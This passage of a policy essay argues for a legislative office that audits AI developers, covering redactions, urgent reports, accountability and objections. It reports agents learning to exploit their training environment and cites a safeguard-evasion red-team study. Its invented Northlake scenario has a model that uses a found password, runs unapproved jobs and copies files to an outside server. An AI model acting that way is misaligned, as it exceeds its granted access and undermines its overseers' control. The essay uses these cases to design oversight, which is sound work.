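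In the United States, members of the congressional intelligence committees read classified material themselves, but they may be unable to use what they learn. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's committee, wrote to the Vice President that he could not properly evaluate what he had heard about a secret surveillance programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A legislator reading about a model's hidden behaviour would have the same problem without security-cleared technical advisers, and the minority party would need advisers of its own.

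A workable rule for AI can be inferred by combining the two countries' methods. A small cross-party group and its advisers would read the full report in a secure room. The public version would list every finding, at least by subject and seriousness, and give the number of passages removed and the reasons. The developer could argue for a redaction, but the head of the office would decide.

A secret version of a report makes it easier to hide bad findings, and a whole report can be withheld in the same way. In October 2024, around 40 researchers in a US government exercise found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of several AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, officials never published the finished report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A fixed publication date that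 nobody outside the audit office can change would help more than any promise of openness.

Redactions to protect trade secrets need to meet a stricter test than redactions of dangerous information. A person who had dealt with the developers told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. If the same test applies to both kinds of redaction, developers will probably claim that a lot of embarrassing material is a trade secret.

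### Urgent reports

Yearly reports are frequent enough for a hospital building programme, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change, with occasional deep reviews of management, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

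The Hugging Face incident shows why the yearly audit cycle would fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken. Training sometimes rewarded them for it. An auditor reading those records at the time might have raised the alarm, though that is far from certain, because OpenAI's own staff had the same signs and did not prevent the breach.

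The head of the office should be able to issue an urgent report without asking a committee first, and the report should count as delivered when the legislature's clerk receives it, so that an election can't delay it. Faster reports will contain more mistakes, and a false alarm could badly hurt a company about to sell shares to the public. An urgent report should therefore state only what happened and what the office does not yet know.

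### Who answers when there is no minister

A ministry's senior official has to answer to a legislative committee. An AI developer's chief executive answers to directors and shareholders, so a legislature can summon the chief executive but cannot remove or reassign them.

Having a minister in charge does not guarantee a quick response. One of the algorithms that failed the Dutch audit in 2022 was a police system for predicting crime, which nobody had checked for bias. The Netherlands Court of Audit found the police's response "particularly worrying" and asked the responsible minister to step in. The police kept the system until December 2025, when they said its value was unclear because it had never had clear goals, according to NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*. The Algorithm Register's entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, mentions an evaluation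 by the police themselves.

Another Dutch case went faster. Government inspectors found that the probation service had been using swapped formulas since 2018 in a tool for predicting reoffending. The service used its system in about 44,000 cases a year, and the tool also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners (DutchNews.nl, 2026). OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026) reports that the service suspended the tool. Two cases prove little, but an AI office would do well to lead with findings like the swapped formulas, which are much harder to dispute than a missing check for bias.

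For a private company, the law has to create the duty to answer. It could require each developer to name an executive who must reply in writing within 30 days and appear in person if a committee asks. It could also require a regulator to publish its own reply, with reasons if it decides to do nothing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Lori Trahan making a related case for putting oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

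Other bodies could also act on a finding. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident. Government departments could stop buying a model until its developer had dealt with a finding, which might work faster than a hearing if the company has large public contracts.

### An invented incident, from discovery to hearing

Suppose Northlake, an invented American developer, uses an unreleased model to write code for its own engineers. One night the model finds a password in a shared file, runs unapproved computing jobs for nine hours and copies some files to a contractor's server. Staff stop it in the morning and record the incident as a configuration fault. A manager decides that nobody outside the company needs to be told.

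Northlake may not have broken any reporting law. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and that even the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The audit office finds out only because it can read records that Northlake was not required to send to anyone.

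In this hypothetical example, Congress has created the office and given the Commerce Department emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act. The days in the table are invented.

| Day | What happens | Who decides | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Computing records show nine hours that match no approved job | An auditor | Brundage and colleagues |
| 1 | The office demands the logs | Lead auditor | The 1975 energy law |
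| 4 | Northlake offers a summary, and the office warns that it will report a refusal | Head of the office | Brundage's team, who want auditors to draw adverse conclusions from refusals |
| 6 | Northlake hands over the logs | Northlake's chief lawyer | Inference |
| 9 | A second team repeats the analysis and agrees | Chief scientist | The re-checks in Gujarat |
| 10 | The office declares the finding urgent and gives Northlake 48 hours to correct facts | Head of the office | British fact-checking, with an invented deadline |
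| 12 | The full report goes to Commerce and to the committee's chair and senior minority member at the same time | Head of the office | The FRONTIER Act for Commerce, inference for the committee |
| 14 | Commerce orders Northlake to cut the model off from outside networks | Secretary of Commerce | The FRONTIER Act |
| 20 | Members and their cleared advisers question Northlake in private | Committee chair, within a legal deadline | Intelligence oversight |
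| 33 | The public version appears | Head of the office | Inference |
| 47 | Northlake's named executive and a Commerce official testify in public | Committee chair, or the senior minority member if the chair sets no date | Inference |

The first step is the most likely to fail. If the model had done the same thing inside an approved job, there would have been no gap in the computing records. The office would then have depended on an employee willing to report what happened, so it would need a protected channel for whistleblowers.

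An AI developer might go to court instead of handing over its logs. The GAO's dispute with Merck over access to records lasted about nine years. To avoid such delays, the law would have to make companies produce records first and argue afterwards, perhaps with a judge holding any disputed pages.

The Secretary of Commerce could decide on day 14 to do nothing, and the office could not overrule that decision. Northlake's model might then keep running with its network access for weeks. But the committee would already know about the warning, and on day 33 the public would learn that the office had sent it and Commerce had not acted. Twelve days is too long if the danger is immediate, so the head of the office should be able to telephone Commerce on day 1 with an unconfirmed warning.

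### The case against the whole idea

The most obvious objection is that legislatures are slow. The design above partly avoids this delay, because the office informs the regulator and the committee at the same time and publishes without waiting for either. But it does not speed up new laws. If Northlake's conduct was legal, only Congress could make it illegal, and its record with the GAO's recommendations is not encouraging.

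Legislatures are also partisan, and the fight over Eric Ueland's nomination suggests what could happen to an AI auditor whose findings might move share prices. A majority could install a friend of the industry, or someone determined to punish it. I don't think there is a complete answer to this, but oversight by the executive has the same defect and is less open, since an office that reports to a legislature has to inform the opposition too. The Trump administration has declined to publish the framework under which it reviews AI models, and organisations from both left and right have asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

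Legislators' lack of expertise matters less than it first seems, because the chief scientist would judge whether a test was well designed. Legislators would have to ask questions such as why a manager recorded a break-in as a configuration fault, which politicians are quite good at. They would do worse with a report whose main finding was a disputed probability.

The objection about borders is largely right. Semafor reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by Britain's institute. A British statute could compel Anthropic's British office to answer questions, but probably not to send a model from California. Brundage and colleagues note that Chinese law restricts sending important data abroad and that American export controls can also block access. Even the PCAOB has trouble working across borders. *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped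 Authority* (Perera, 2026) covers a lawsuit by three accountants from Southeast Asia whom the board had required to fly to Washington at their own expense.

Congress could require audits of most of the leading developers, because they are American. Other parliaments would have to rely on what Congress published, negotiate access in exchange for letting developers sell in their markets, or work together. The twelve European audit offices completed a joint audit, but it took almost two years even though they were examining their own governments.

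Finally, developers already face embedded assessors, state laws and European officials, and may soon face licensed verifiers. An audit office could add yet another request for the same logs. The PCAOB's experience suggests that overlap can also harm the weaker body. In March 2026 the SEC advertised jobs in a new group that would pursue violations of auditing standards, which the PCAOB also pursues. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may be taking over as the main enforcer. It also quotes the SEC's chief accountant as saying that firms "slow roll" the PCAOB's cases, because the law keeps those cases secret until they end.

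An office that only carried out examinations and published the results would overlap less with a regulator that gives orders. It could leave most of the testing to others and repeat a sample of it, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Congress could try this cheaply by expanding the GAO's yearly report on licensed verifiers. The GAO would need the right to re-run a few of the verifiers' tests each year and the money to hire people who can do it. This would take a much smaller office than the one described here, and would show fairly quickly whether the verifiers' reports could be trusted.
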